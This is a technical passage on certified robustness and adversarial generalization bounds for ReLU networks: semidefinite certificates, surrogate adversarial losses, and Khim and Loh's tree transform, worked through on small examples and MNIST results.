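The product of norms is loose because it lets the adversary push every hidden neuron in its worst direction, even when no single perturbation could do that. A network with one hidden layer is simple enough that we can consider all the neurons together. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang did so in 2018 by computing from the network an upper bound, which they called a certificate, on the harm any attack within the permitted radius can do. Later that year, Yin and colleagues turned the certificate into a surrogate adversarial loss and proved a generalization bound for it.

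### From the worst perturbation to the steepest gradient

Suppose the network has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons and gives each class a score, $f(x)=W_2\,\rho(W_1x)$. The adversary may change each input coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ and wants some wrong class to overtake the correct one. Write $v$ for the wrong class's output weights minus the correct class's. The lead of the wrong class is then

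$$g(x)=v^{\top}\rho(W_1x),$$

which is negative when the network prefers the correct class.

Now move in a straight line from $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$. At each point on the way, the gradient of $g$ determines how fast the lead changes. No coordinate moves by more than $\varepsilon$ in total, so the lead can grow by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, taken where that sum is largest:

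$$g(x')\le g(x)+\varepsilon\max_{z\in B(x)}\|\nabla g(z)\|_1 .$$

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and this is the exact formula from before. In a network, the gradient changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off. Let $s_j$ be 1 if hidden neuron $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. Then $\nabla g=W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is the diagonal matrix with $v$ on its diagonal.

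The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector $t$ of plus and minus ones, since the best $t$ copies the sign of each entry. This gives

$$\max_{z\in B(x)}\|\nabla g(z)\|_1\;\le\;\max_{s\in\{0,1\}^m,\;t\in\{-1,1\}^d}\;t^{\top}W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s .$$

The right-hand side allows every pattern of active and inactive neurons, including patterns that no input near $x$ can produce. The input $x$ has therefore dropped out of the problem altogether. Writing $s=(\mathbf 1+u)/2$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $u$ is another vector of signs, turns the objective into

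$$\tfrac12\,t^{\top}W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)(\mathbf 1+u).$$

For a given $u$ the best $t$ is obvious, but there are still $2^m$ choices of $u$.

### Relaxing the search

The next step is to write the objective as a quadratic form in one long vector, $q=(1,t,u)$, with $d+m+1$ entries. The objective equals $\tfrac14q^{\top}Qq$ for

$$Q(v,W_1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&v^{\top}W_1&0\\ W_1^{\top}v&0&W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)\\ 0&\mathrm{diag}(v)W_1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

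Multiplying out confirms it: $q^{\top}Qq=2v^{\top}W_1t+2t^{\top}W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)u$, which is four times the objective.

The same quantity is $\tfrac14\langle Q,qq^{\top}\rangle$, where the angle brackets mean that we multiply corresponding entries of the two matrices and add up the results. The matrix $qq^{\top}$ has ones on its diagonal, has rank one, and is positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the inner products of some list of vectors. The rank condition makes the search hard, so the certificate drops it and allows any positive semidefinite matrix $P$ with diagonal entries of at most 1:

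$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}g(x')\;\le\;g(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\max_{P\succeq0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le1}\langle Q(v,W_1),P\rangle .$$

This is a semidefinite programme, which standard software can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Its optimal value is at least that of the original search, because every $qq^{\top}$ is still allowed. Goemans and Williamson used the same relaxation in 1995 to approximate the maximum cut of a graph.

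The relaxation replaces each sign with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two signs with an inner product, which can take any value from −1 to 1 instead of only those two. The relaxed value stays below 1.79 times the exact one by Grothendieck's inequality, which applies because every nonzero block of $Q$ pairs $t$ with something else. The earlier steps have no such limit, since the bound they give for an input can reflect a steep gradient that occurs only far from it.

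### Checking the matrix

The preprint of Yin and colleagues' paper gives a slightly different $Q$. Its first row is $(0,\;0,\;\mathbf 1^{\top}W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v))$, which pairs the vector of ones with the activation signs $u$ instead of the input signs $t$. The error is easy to miss because the dimensions fit either way. With this $Q$, the objective becomes $\tfrac12(\mathbf 1+t)^{\top}W_1^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(v)u$, and the resulting value is not always an upper bound.

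A single neuron is enough to show this. The neuron $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ has $W_1=(1,-1)$ and $v=1$. At the input $(1,0)$, raising $x_1$ by $\varepsilon$ and lowering $x_2$ by $\varepsilon$ increases the output by $2\varepsilon$. With the printed matrix, the contribution of the ones is $1-1=0$, which leaves $\tfrac12(t_1-t_2)u$. This is at most 1, even after relaxation, so the bound allows a change of only $\varepsilon$. The corrected matrix gives $\tfrac12(t_1-t_2)(1+u)$, which has a maximum of 2, so the bound becomes $2\varepsilon$ and equals the actual increase.

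The generalization bound still holds after the correction, because its proof uses only the sizes of the entries of $Q$ and $P$, and the same estimate holds for both versions of $Q$. The misprint also doesn't imply that any experiments were wrong, since those depend on the matrix in the code.

### The certificate on a small network

The two-neuron network from the previous section, $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ at the input $(1,0)$ with $\varepsilon=0.5$, has a clean score of 2 and a lowest attainable score of 1. If we replace the signs with vectors and choose the best vectors for $t$, the corrected programme becomes

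$$\tfrac12\max\big(\|2a+u_1+u_2\|_2+\|u_1-u_2\|_2\big),$$

where $a$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are vectors of length 1, and $a$ stands for the leading 1 in $q$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were signs, they could agree, for a total of $\tfrac12(4+0)=2$, or disagree, for a total of $\tfrac12(2+2)=2$. As vectors, they can sit at right angles to each other, with $a$ halfway between. The total is then $\tfrac12(2+\sqrt2+\sqrt2)=1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, which is the maximum.

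| Bound | Largest change per unit of $\varepsilon$ | Score guaranteed at $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Ramp loss ($\gamma=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of $\ell_\infty$ norms | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms, times $\sqrt d$ | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Semidefinite certificate | 2.41 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Exact search over signs | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The certificate does better than both products because it requires, if only approximately, that the two neurons respond to the same perturbation. The misprinted matrix also gives 2.41 here, because swapping $t$ and $u$ changes nothing in a network whose weight matrix is symmetric and whose output weights are equal. Testing the formula on this example would therefore not reveal the error.

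### Training against the certificate

The certificate would be of limited use if it could only describe finished networks, most of which turn out to have poor certificates. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore trained a network to minimise it. Solving a semidefinite programme at every training step would be too slow, so they used a dual bound. Take any list $c$ of $d+m+1$ nonnegative numbers. For every permitted $P$,

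$$\langle Q,P\rangle=\langle Q-\mathrm{diag}(c),P\rangle+\sum_ic_iP_{ii}\;\le\;(d+m+1)\,\lambda^+\big(Q-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_ic_i ,$$

where $\lambda^+$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The inequality holds because each diagonal entry of $P$ is at most 1, so together they add up to at most $d+m+1$.

Every choice of $c$ gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact value of the programme. Gradient descent can thus adjust $c$ and the weights at the same time, and a valid certificate is available throughout training. Each step needs only the top eigenvector of one matrix for each pair of classes. With ten classes there are 45 pairs. Picking one class at random at each step and updating only the nine pairs that include it saved further time.

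They tested the method on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained five networks with 500 hidden neurons each: one with ordinary training, two with penalties on the norms of their weights, one with adversarial training against PGD, and one to minimise the certificate. For each network, they computed the certificate and simpler bounds from Frobenius and spectral norms on the 10,000 test images. They then ran PGD from five random starting points to get a lower bound on the worst-case error.

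For the network trained on the certificate, they proved that no attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ could cause more than 35% test error. PGD caused about 16%, so the worst-case error lay between the two. The certificate was tighter than the norm bounds on all five networks, but only the network trained on it was both robust and provably so. The adversarially trained network did better under attack, with an error of 11%, but its certificate was too high to guarantee anything useful.

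A comparison with Kolter and Wong's certificate, which uses linear programmes, showed that such results depend strongly on how the network is trained. Kolter and Wong supplied a network of the same size, which they had trained to minimise their own bound.

| Network, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programme bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
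| Trained on the linear-programme bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network appears to have almost no robustness when evaluated with the other network's bound. The figures of 99% and 93% reflect slack in the bounds rather than real weakness, because each network's own bound proves that it resists every attack on most images. Training removes slack only from the bound that it minimises.

The 35% result is now mainly of historical interest. Kolter and Wong's method already extended to deeper networks, and they certified an error of at most 5.7% for a convolutional network with four layers. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then introduced a different relaxation that also handles several layers. The original certificate is still useful for generalization theory, though, because its semidefinite programme depends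 only on the weights, whereas Kolter and Wong solve a separate problem for each input.

### From certificate to surrogate loss

The certificate gives one penalty for every pair of classes. Yin and colleagues reduce these to a single number. Let $w_k$ be the output weights of class $k$, and define

$$\kappa(f)=\frac12\max_{k,\;z=\pm1}\;\max_{P\succeq0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le1}\langle z\,Q(w_k,W_1),P\rangle .$$

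Their surrogate is the ramp loss of the clean margin minus a penalty,

$$\hat\ell(f,x,y)=\phi_\gamma\big(M(f(x),y)-\varepsilon\,\kappa(f)\big),$$

where $M$ is the margin and $\phi_\gamma$ is the ramp loss. They prove that it is at least 1 whenever some permitted perturbation changes the answer to a wrong one.

The penalty contains $\varepsilon/2$, while the certificate contains $\varepsilon/4$. The factor of two comes from splitting each pair of classes. The certificate applies to $v=w_{y'}-w_y$, the difference between two sets of output weights, and $Q$ is linear in $v$. The maximum for a difference is at most the sum of the maxima for the two parts, one for $w_{y'}$ and one for $-w_y$. Each part is at most the largest value over all classes and both signs, so the sum is at most twice that value. (The sign $z$ turns out to be redundant. Reversing all the vectors that stand for $t$ changes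 the sign of $\langle Q,P\rangle$, so $Q$ and $-Q$ have the same maximum.)

Splitting can loosen the bound, because adding the same vector to the output weights of every class can change $\kappa$ without changing any margin or prediction. We can write the two-neuron network as a two-class network with output weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the penalty is 1.21, the guaranteed margin is 0.79, and splitting does not loosen the bound. With output weights $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, every margin is the same, but the penalty doubles to 2.41, the guaranteed margin falls to $-0.41$, and the surrogate loss rises from 0.21 to 1. For the same reason, we can't infer how large Yin and colleagues' surrogate would be on the MNIST network from its 35% certificate, which treats each pair of classes directly. The surrogate could be much larger.

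They gain a penalty that is the same for every input and label, which makes the statistics easy but the surrogate coarse. At the input $(-5,0)$, both neurons of the small network are inactive throughout the ball, so the output is zero there and the adversary cannot change it. The surrogate still subtracts 1.21, as it does at $(1,0)$. A very steep gradient in one remote part of the input space raises the penalty on every example.

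### The generalization bound

Yin and colleagues prove their bound for networks whose weights satisfy four limits. The spectral norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are at most $s_1$ and $s_2$. The absolute values of all the entries of $W_1$ add up to at most $b_1$, and the Euclidean lengths of the output weight vectors $w_k$, one for each class, add up to at most $b_2$. Let $d_{\max}$ be the largest of the input dimension, the number of hidden neurons and the number of classes, and let $\|X\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of the squares of all the training inputs' coordinates. For any fixed $\gamma>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class has a robust error of at most

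$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1\big[M(f(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma+\varepsilon\,\kappa(f)\big]+\frac1\gamma\Big(A+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\sqrt n}\Big)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where

$$A=60\,s_1s_2\,\|X\|_F\,\frac{\log n\,\log(2d_{\max})}{n}\Big[(b_1/s_1)^{2/3}+(b_2/s_2)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}+\frac4{n^{3/2}} .$$

The first term of the bound is the share of training examples that the network does not classify correctly by a margin of more than $\gamma$ after the penalty. It is an upper bound on the average surrogate loss, and computing it requires solving one semidefinite programme per class and evaluating the network once on each training image. The quantity $A$, from the covering argument of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, bounds the complexity of the network without an adversary. Only the term $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/\sqrt n$ is due to the adversary.

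That term is short to derive because the penalty, like the one from the product of norms, does not depend on the example. It contributes to the Rademacher complexity

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_f\Big(-\varepsilon\,\kappa(f)\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\Big)\Big].$$

Since $\kappa$ is never negative, the supremum can be positive only when the sum of the signs is negative, which happens at most half the time. The contribution is therefore at most $\varepsilon\,\kappa_{\max}/(2\sqrt n)$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest possible $\kappa$.

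It remains to bound $\kappa_{\max}$. No entry of a positive semidefinite matrix with diagonal entries of at most 1 can exceed 1 in absolute value, since each entry is an inner product of two vectors of length at most 1. So $\langle Q,P\rangle$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Q$. The matrix contains $\mathrm{diag}(w_k)W_1$ twice, once transposed. It also contains $w_k^{\top}W_1$ twice, and the entries of that row are the column sums of $\mathrm{diag}(w_k)W_1$, so their absolute values cannot add up to more. Altogether,

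$$\langle Q(w_k,W_1),P\rangle\;\le\;4\sum_{j,i}|w_{k,j}|\,|(W_1)_{ji}|\;\le\;4b_1b_2,$$

because no single output weight is larger than $b_2$. Hence $\kappa_{\max}\le2b_1b_2$, and the penalty contributes at most $\varepsilon b_1b_2/\sqrt n$ to the complexity. The standard Rademacher bound doubles the complexity, and the ramp loss contributes the factor $1/\gamma$, which together produce the adversary's term in the bound.

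Yin and colleagues reach the same constant slightly differently. They do not use the fact that the sum is negative only half the time, so they bound the contribution by $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/\sqrt n$, but their final statement omits the doubling, which offsets the looser bound. For $A$, nothing offsets the missing factor of 2, so following the steps of their proof gives constants of 120 and 8 instead of 60 and 4. The correction doesn't affect how the bound depends on $n$ or $d$.

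Even with the smaller constants, the guarantee is far too weak for a dataset like MNIST. If the inputs have Euclidean length $b$, no margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,s_1s_2b$, so a larger $\gamma$ would make every training example count as an error. The limits $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also at least as large as the spectral norms. Putting these facts together, the first term of $A$, after division by $\gamma$, is at least

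$$\frac{120\log n\,\log(2d_{\max})}{\sqrt n}$$

for any $\gamma$ that could be of use. With 60,000 training images and $d_{\max}=784$ this is about 40, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The number of examples would have to reach roughly 300 million before the term could fall below 1. This weakness has nothing to do with the adversary, since the same term appears when $\varepsilon=0$. The theorem is therefore informative about which quantities matter, and not about the error of any particular network.

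### What the limit on absolute weights does for dimension

The adversary's term in the theorem contains no power of $d$, although Yin and colleagues also proved that the adversarial complexity grows at least like $\sqrt{d/n}$ when only the spectral norms are limited. The difference comes from the limit on the first layer. As with a linear classifier, the damage to each neuron depends on the sum of its absolute weights, which an entrywise $\ell_1$ limit restricts directly. A Euclidean limit of 1 still allows this sum to reach $\sqrt d$, when the weights are spread evenly over all $d$ pixels. If we replaced $b_1$ with a limit on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), the same derivation would bring back a factor of $\sqrt d$.

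A logarithmic dependence on dimension remains through the factor $\log(2d_{\max})$, which comes from the covering argument for the unperturbed network, where weight matrices with up to $d$ columns must be approximated. This factor grows slowly. If the hidden layer is no wider than the input, going from MNIST's 784 inputs to the 150,528 of a 224 by 224 colour image raises it from 7.4 to 12.6, whereas a factor of $\sqrt d$ would grow almost fourteenfold.

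The theorem thus has no explicit polynomial dependence on dimension, but its constants may still depend on it. The factor $\|X\|_F$ usually grows with the number of pixels, and so does $b_1$ unless training keeps the weights sparse or small. A first layer with 500 neurons, 784 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01 has $b_1=3920$. With $b_2=1$, $\gamma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 60,000 examples, the adversary's term is 3.2, which is already too large to be useful. Quadrupling the number of inputs at the same average weight would quadruple the term. The limit helps only if a network can fit the data with a small total weight, which is plausible when few pixels matter but much less so when the evidence is spread across the whole image.

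### The experiments on regularization and dimension

If the theory holds in practice, a training penalty on the absolute weights should narrow the robust generalization gap. Yin and colleagues tested this first with linear classifiers on MNIST, for which the worst perturbation has a formula. They used only 1,000 random training images so that the gap would be large enough to see. They minimized the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and ran each combination of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ ten times with fresh samples. The gap shrank as $\lambda$ increased.

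A second experiment set $\lambda=0$ and varied the dimension. Smaller images with 196 pixels came from merging each block of four pixels into one, and larger images with 3136 pixels came from replacing each pixel of value $a$ with four pixels of value $a/2$. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image. The gap grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts.

Enlarging the images to four times as many pixels, however, is equivalent to doubling $\varepsilon$ on the original images. To give an enlarged image the same score as the original, the four weights on each block must add up to twice the original weight. The sum of the absolute weights therefore at least doubles, and so does the damage from a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. This agrees with the factor $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in the linear theory, but it is not really a separate finding about dimension, because an experiment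 with a stronger adversary on the original 784-pixel images would have shown the same thing.

The neural network experiment used all of MNIST and a network with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Yin and colleagues trained the network against PGD with the same penalty on the absolute values of the weights, then attacked the training and test images with PGD. The gap again shrank as the penalty increased.

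This result is encouraging for $\ell_1$ regularization, but it does not test the theorem about the surrogate. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, and this network has four layers of weights. Yin and colleagues also measured the error under PGD rather than the surrogate loss. The PGD error is a lower bound on the worst-case error, while the surrogate is an upper bound, and the gap in one could shrink while the gap in the other stayed the same. One would also expect almost any penalty that restricts a network's weights to narrow the gap, with or without an adversary, so the experiment cannot show that the theorem's explanation is the right one.

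One could test this directly by training networks with one hidden layer under different limits on the absolute weights of the first layer, solving the semidefinite programmes, and comparing the average surrogate loss on training and test images. By the argument above, the penalty $\varepsilon\,\kappa(f)$ would be the same for both sets. Any gap in the surrogate loss would therefore come from differences in the clean margins, and would depend on how many margins are close enough to the penalty for those differences to change the ramp loss.

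## The tree transform for deeper networks

The semidefinite surrogate works only for networks with one hidden layer because its objective has to be quadratic. With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products of the on-off states of both layers, and multiplying these by the signs that express the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm makes the objective cubic. Khim and Loh's surrogate does not use the gradient. It works at any depth, for $\ell_p$ perturbations with any $p\ge1$, and for any activation function that is increasing, 1-Lipschitz and zero at zero, such as the ReLU or the hyperbolic tangent. It lets the adversary choose a separate perturbation for every path through the network, which a real adversary cannot do, and this makes the worst case easy to write down.

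### Moving the maximum inside the function

For two classes and a loss that never increases with $yf(x)$, the worst input is the one with the lowest score if the label is $+1$ and the highest if it is $-1$. Khim and Loh's supremum transform replaces $f$ with exactly that score:

$$\Psi f(x,y)=\begin{cases}\min_{x'\in B(x)}f(x')&\text{if }y=+1,\\[2pt]\max_{x'\in B(x)}f(x')&\text{if }y=-1.\end{cases}$$

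The worst-case loss of $f$ at $x$ then exactly equals the ordinary loss of $\Psi f$ at $x$. For a linear classifier, the transform is given by the earlier formula, $\Psi f(x,y)=\langle w,x\rangle-y\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. For a network, the transform still contains the hard optimization over inputs. Khim and Loh therefore move the minimum or maximum inwards one layer at a time until it reaches the first layer, where the function is linear in the input and the formula applies.

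### The proof, one layer at a time

Suppose the label is $+1$, so the adversary wants a low score. Write the network as $f(x)=\sum_jv_j\,\rho(h_j(x))$, where $h_j(x)$ is the value that enters neuron $j$ of the last hidden layer, before the activation function $\rho$. Then

$$\min_{x'}\sum_jv_j\,\rho(h_j(x'))\;\ge\;\sum_j\min_{x'}v_j\,\rho(h_j(x'))\;=\;\sum_{v_j>0}v_j\,\rho\big(\min_{x'}h_j(x')\big)+\sum_{v_j<0}v_j\,\rho\big(\max_{x'}h_j(x')\big).$$

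Only the inequality introduces slack, because its left side uses the same perturbation for every neuron, while its right side allows a different one for each. The equality holds because $\rho$ is increasing, so a neuron with a positive output weight contributes least to the output when its input is as low as possible, and one with a negative output weight when its input is as high as possible.

Each $\min h_j$ and $\max h_j$ is the same kind of problem for a network with one layer fewer, so the step applies again. In a network with $L$ weight matrices, $L-1$ repetitions reach the first hidden layer. Neuron $j$ in that layer receives $\langle a_j,x\rangle$, where $a_j$ is the $j$th row of $W_1$, and the adversary can lower or raise this value by up to $\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q$.

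The resulting expression is the tree transform $Tf$. With two hidden layers, it is

$$Tf(x,y)=\sum_kv_k\,\rho\Big(\sum_ju_{kj}\,\rho\big(\langle a_j,x\rangle-y\,\mathrm{sgn}(v_ku_{kj})\,\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q\big)\Big),$$

where $u_{kj}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the first hidden layer to neuron $k$ in the second. The product $v_ku_{kj}$ is positive if raising neuron $j$ raises the output along this path, and negative if it lowers it. The same first-layer neuron can thus be pushed down on one path and up on another, which no real input could do. If we draw a separate copy of the neuron for every path, the network becomes a tree.

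For the label $-1$, the same argument works with minima and maxima exchanged. Altogether, $Tf(x,+1)$ is at most the lowest score in the ball and $Tf(x,-1)$ is at least the highest, so

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)=\ell(\Psi f(x,y),y)\le\ell(Tf(x,y),y).$$

This is Khim and Loh's Proposition 3, and it makes $\ell(Tf(x,y),y)$ a surrogate adversarial loss.

On the two-neuron network $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,0)$ with $\varepsilon=0.5$, both hidden neurons receive 1 and both rows of weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 2. The transform lowers each neuron's input by 1, to 0, and gives a score of $0+0=0$. The true worst score is 1. With $\gamma=1$, the tree transform therefore gives a ramp loss of 1 where the worst-case loss is 0, and does no better than the product of norms. (The semidefinite certificate guarantees 0.79.)

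At other inputs, the tree transform does much better than the product of norms. At $(-5,0)$, both neurons receive $-5$, and raising or lowering this by 1 leaves them inactive, so the transform gives the exact value, 0. The product of norms gives $0-0.5\times4=-2$. Khim and Loh prove in general that $Tf$ differs from $f$ by at most $\varepsilon\max_j\|a_j\|_q\prod_{j\ge2}\|W_j\|_\infty$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, this bound equals the correction that the product of norms subtracts, so the tree transform never gives a larger loss than the product of norms.

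### The complexity of the transformed class

Khim and Loh bound the Rademacher complexity of the transformed networks in terms of four limits. The inputs have Euclidean length at most $b$. The first weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most $\alpha_{1,F}$, and each of its rows has $\ell_q$ norm at most $\alpha_{1,q}$. For every later matrix, the largest sum of absolute values in a row, $\|W_j\|_\infty$, is at most $\alpha_j$. If $T\mathcal F$ is the class of transformed networks, their Lemma 2 states that

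$$\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le G\,\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n},\qquad G=\Big(\prod_{j=2}^{L}\alpha_j\Big)\big(\alpha_{1,F}\,b+\alpha_{1,q}\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The adversary contributes only the term with $\varepsilon$, and the same argument gives the rest for unperturbed inputs. The proof uses Golowich and colleagues' version of layer peeling, which failed for the worst-case loss because the worst input depends on all the weights. Here the inputs $x_i$ are fixed, and the adversary only adds a constant to, or subtracts it from, each first-layer neuron on each path. The constant's size depends on the first layer's weights, and the upper layers affect only its sign.

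Peeling normally doubles the bound at every layer. To avoid this, the proof puts the sum inside an exponential and takes a logarithm at the end:

$$n\,\mathfrak R_S(T\mathcal F)\le\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i\,Tf(x_i,y_i)\Big)\Big]\qquad\text{for any }\lambda>0.$$

To remove the top layer, we first apply Hölder's inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over its neurons by $\alpha_L$ times the largest of the neurons' sums in absolute value. Dropping the absolute value introduces a factor of 2, since either the sum or its negative could be the larger, and contraction then removes $\rho$. After $L-1$ rounds, the factors of 2 multiply to $2^{L-1}$, but they are inside the logarithm, so they add only $(L-1)\log2/\lambda$ to the bound.

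What remains is a single first-layer neuron on the worst path, multiplied by the product of the $\alpha_j$. Its contribution is at most

$$\alpha_{1,F}\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|_2+\varepsilon\,\alpha_{1,q}\Big|\sum_i\sigma_iy_i\Big|.$$

The absolute value in the second term covers both signs of the path. On average, the two random sums are at most $b\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt n$, and multiplying by the $\alpha_j$ gives $G\sqrt n$. By a standard concentration inequality, fluctuations around this average add at most $\lambda G^2n/2$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives the stated bound.

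The two-neuron network shows how large the bound is. For the class of networks whose norms are no larger than its own, with $b=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, we have $\alpha_2=2$, $\alpha_{1,F}=2$ and $\alpha_{1,q}=2$, so $G=2(2+1)=6$. The complexity is at most $6\times2.18/\sqrt n$, or about $13/\sqrt n$, and the generalization bound doubles it to about $26/\sqrt n$. Reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 68,000 examples, for a network with six weights. Without an adversary, the same calculation gives about 30,000. The proof needs only the length of the longest row of $W_1$, not the Frobenius norm. Using the row length of $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 reduces the 68,000 to about 44,000.

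A later paper, *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019), notes that the binary bound does not explicitly depend on the input dimension. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it can still depend on the dimension through $\alpha_{1,q}$, as the semidefinite bound does through its limit on absolute weights.

Width can increase the bound in the same way. If a layer receives 500 inputs and its weights are independent normal variables with variance $1/500$, the absolute values of the weights in a typical row add up to about 18. Three such layers above the first multiply the bound by more than 5,000.

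### From complexity to robust risk

For a loss that is 1-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and 1, Khim and Loh's Corollary 2 combines these results. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(Tf(x_i,y_i),y_i)+2G\,\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the ramp loss, the middle term also needs the factor $1/\gamma$.

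The preprint's corollary begins with the equality $R_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb E[\ell(Tf(x,y),y)]$, but Proposition 3 gives only an inequality. If every example were the point $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, the two-neuron network would have robust ramp risk 0 and surrogate risk 1. The equality is correct for linear classifiers, where the corresponding result uses the supremum transform.

The upper bound on the robust risk holds whether the tree transform equals the worst-case loss or only bounds it from above. If the two were equal, the surrogate would have no slack and the theorem would be about the worst-case loss itself. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists the tree transform among the surrogate losses.

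The corollary's second bound is for the cross-entropy loss. It starts from the clean training loss and adds a penalty:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_{\text{xe}}(f(x_i),y_i)+\varepsilon\max_j\|a_j\|_q\prod_{j=2}^{L}\|W_j\|_\infty\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_iTf(x_i,y_i)}}.$$

The complexity and confidence terms are the same as before. The last fraction is the steepness of the loss at the transformed score. Since the loss is convex, its steepness at this lower score limits how much the loss can rise as the score falls to that value.

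This form resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, but it is always at least as loose as the first. In the two-neuron example, the clean loss is 0.13 and the penalty is $2\times0.5=1$, for a total of 1.13. Evaluating the loss directly at the transformed score of 0 gives 0.69, and the true worst-case loss is 0.31. Khim and Loh's proof also caps the cross-entropy loss at 1, so strictly speaking, the result bounds the robust risk of the capped loss.

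### More than two classes, and regression

With $K$ classes, the network has $K$ scores, and Khim and Loh transform each one separately. They lower the score of the correct class and raise every other score, each along its own tree. Even the supremum transform is then loose, because the perturbation that lowers the correct score most may not be the one that raises a wrong score most. For example, if two classes have the scores $x$ and $x-1$, the margin is 1 at every input, but transforming the scores separately gives a margin of $1-2\varepsilon$.

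The multiclass bound uses the ramp loss of the margin. The complexity bound for a single score is unchanged, but its multiplier rises from 2 to $8K/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ramp width ($\rho$ in Khim and Loh). For $K = 10$ classes and $\gamma = 1$, the multiplier is 80. Khim and Loh suggest that an argument based on covering numbers might remove the factor $K$ but add terms that depend on depth.

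Even so, the constants are much smaller than those in Yin and colleagues' bound. For MNIST, with one hidden layer and 60,000 images, the main complexity term in that bound is at least about 40 for any useful $\gamma$. For the multiclass tree bound, no margin can exceed $2\alpha_2\alpha_{1,F}b$, so at that value of $\gamma$ the part of the complexity term that does not involve the adversary is

$$\frac{8K}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}\approx0.36.$$

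A larger $\gamma$ does not help, because it raises the training loss by more than it lowers the complexity term. The bound can therefore, in principle, be informative about an error rate. But a trained network's margins are usually far below the limit that its norms allow, and $\gamma$ has to shrink with them.

In regression, a prediction can be wrong by being too high or too low, so the loss is not monotone. Khim and Loh compute both $Tf(x,-1)$, which is at least the highest output in the ball, and $Tf(x,+1)$, which is at most the lowest, and use whichever gives the larger loss. For the loss $|f(x)-y|^r$, capped at $B^r$, the complexity is multiplied by $4rB^{r-1}$ and the confidence term by $B^r$. With squared error and $B=1$, the complexity multiplier is 8. They state the result for every $r>0$, but it requires $r\ge1$, because for smaller $r$ the loss is infinitely steep where the error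 is zero.

### Two numbers per neuron

Khim and Loh thought their surrogate was practical only for small networks, because the number of paths from the first hidden layer to the output is the product of the widths of all the hidden layers. A network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons each has 125 million paths, and every path has its own perturbation. To reduce the number of distinct perturbations, they suggested restricting the signs of the weights or replacing every $\|a_j\|_q$ with a common upper bound. They expected such restrictions to make the networks less accurate.

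The restrictions turn out to be unnecessary. The part of the tree below a neuron depends on the path above it only through one sign, which determines whether the adversary wants that neuron low or high. All the copies of a neuron with the same sign are identical, so two values per neuron are enough. Call them $l_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest and highest values that the tree transform assigns to the input of neuron $j$. In the first hidden layer,

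$$l_j=\langle a_j,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q,\qquad u_j=\langle a_j,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|a_j\|_q.$$

For a neuron $k$ in a later layer, with incoming weights $w_{kj}$, the layer-by-layer proof gives

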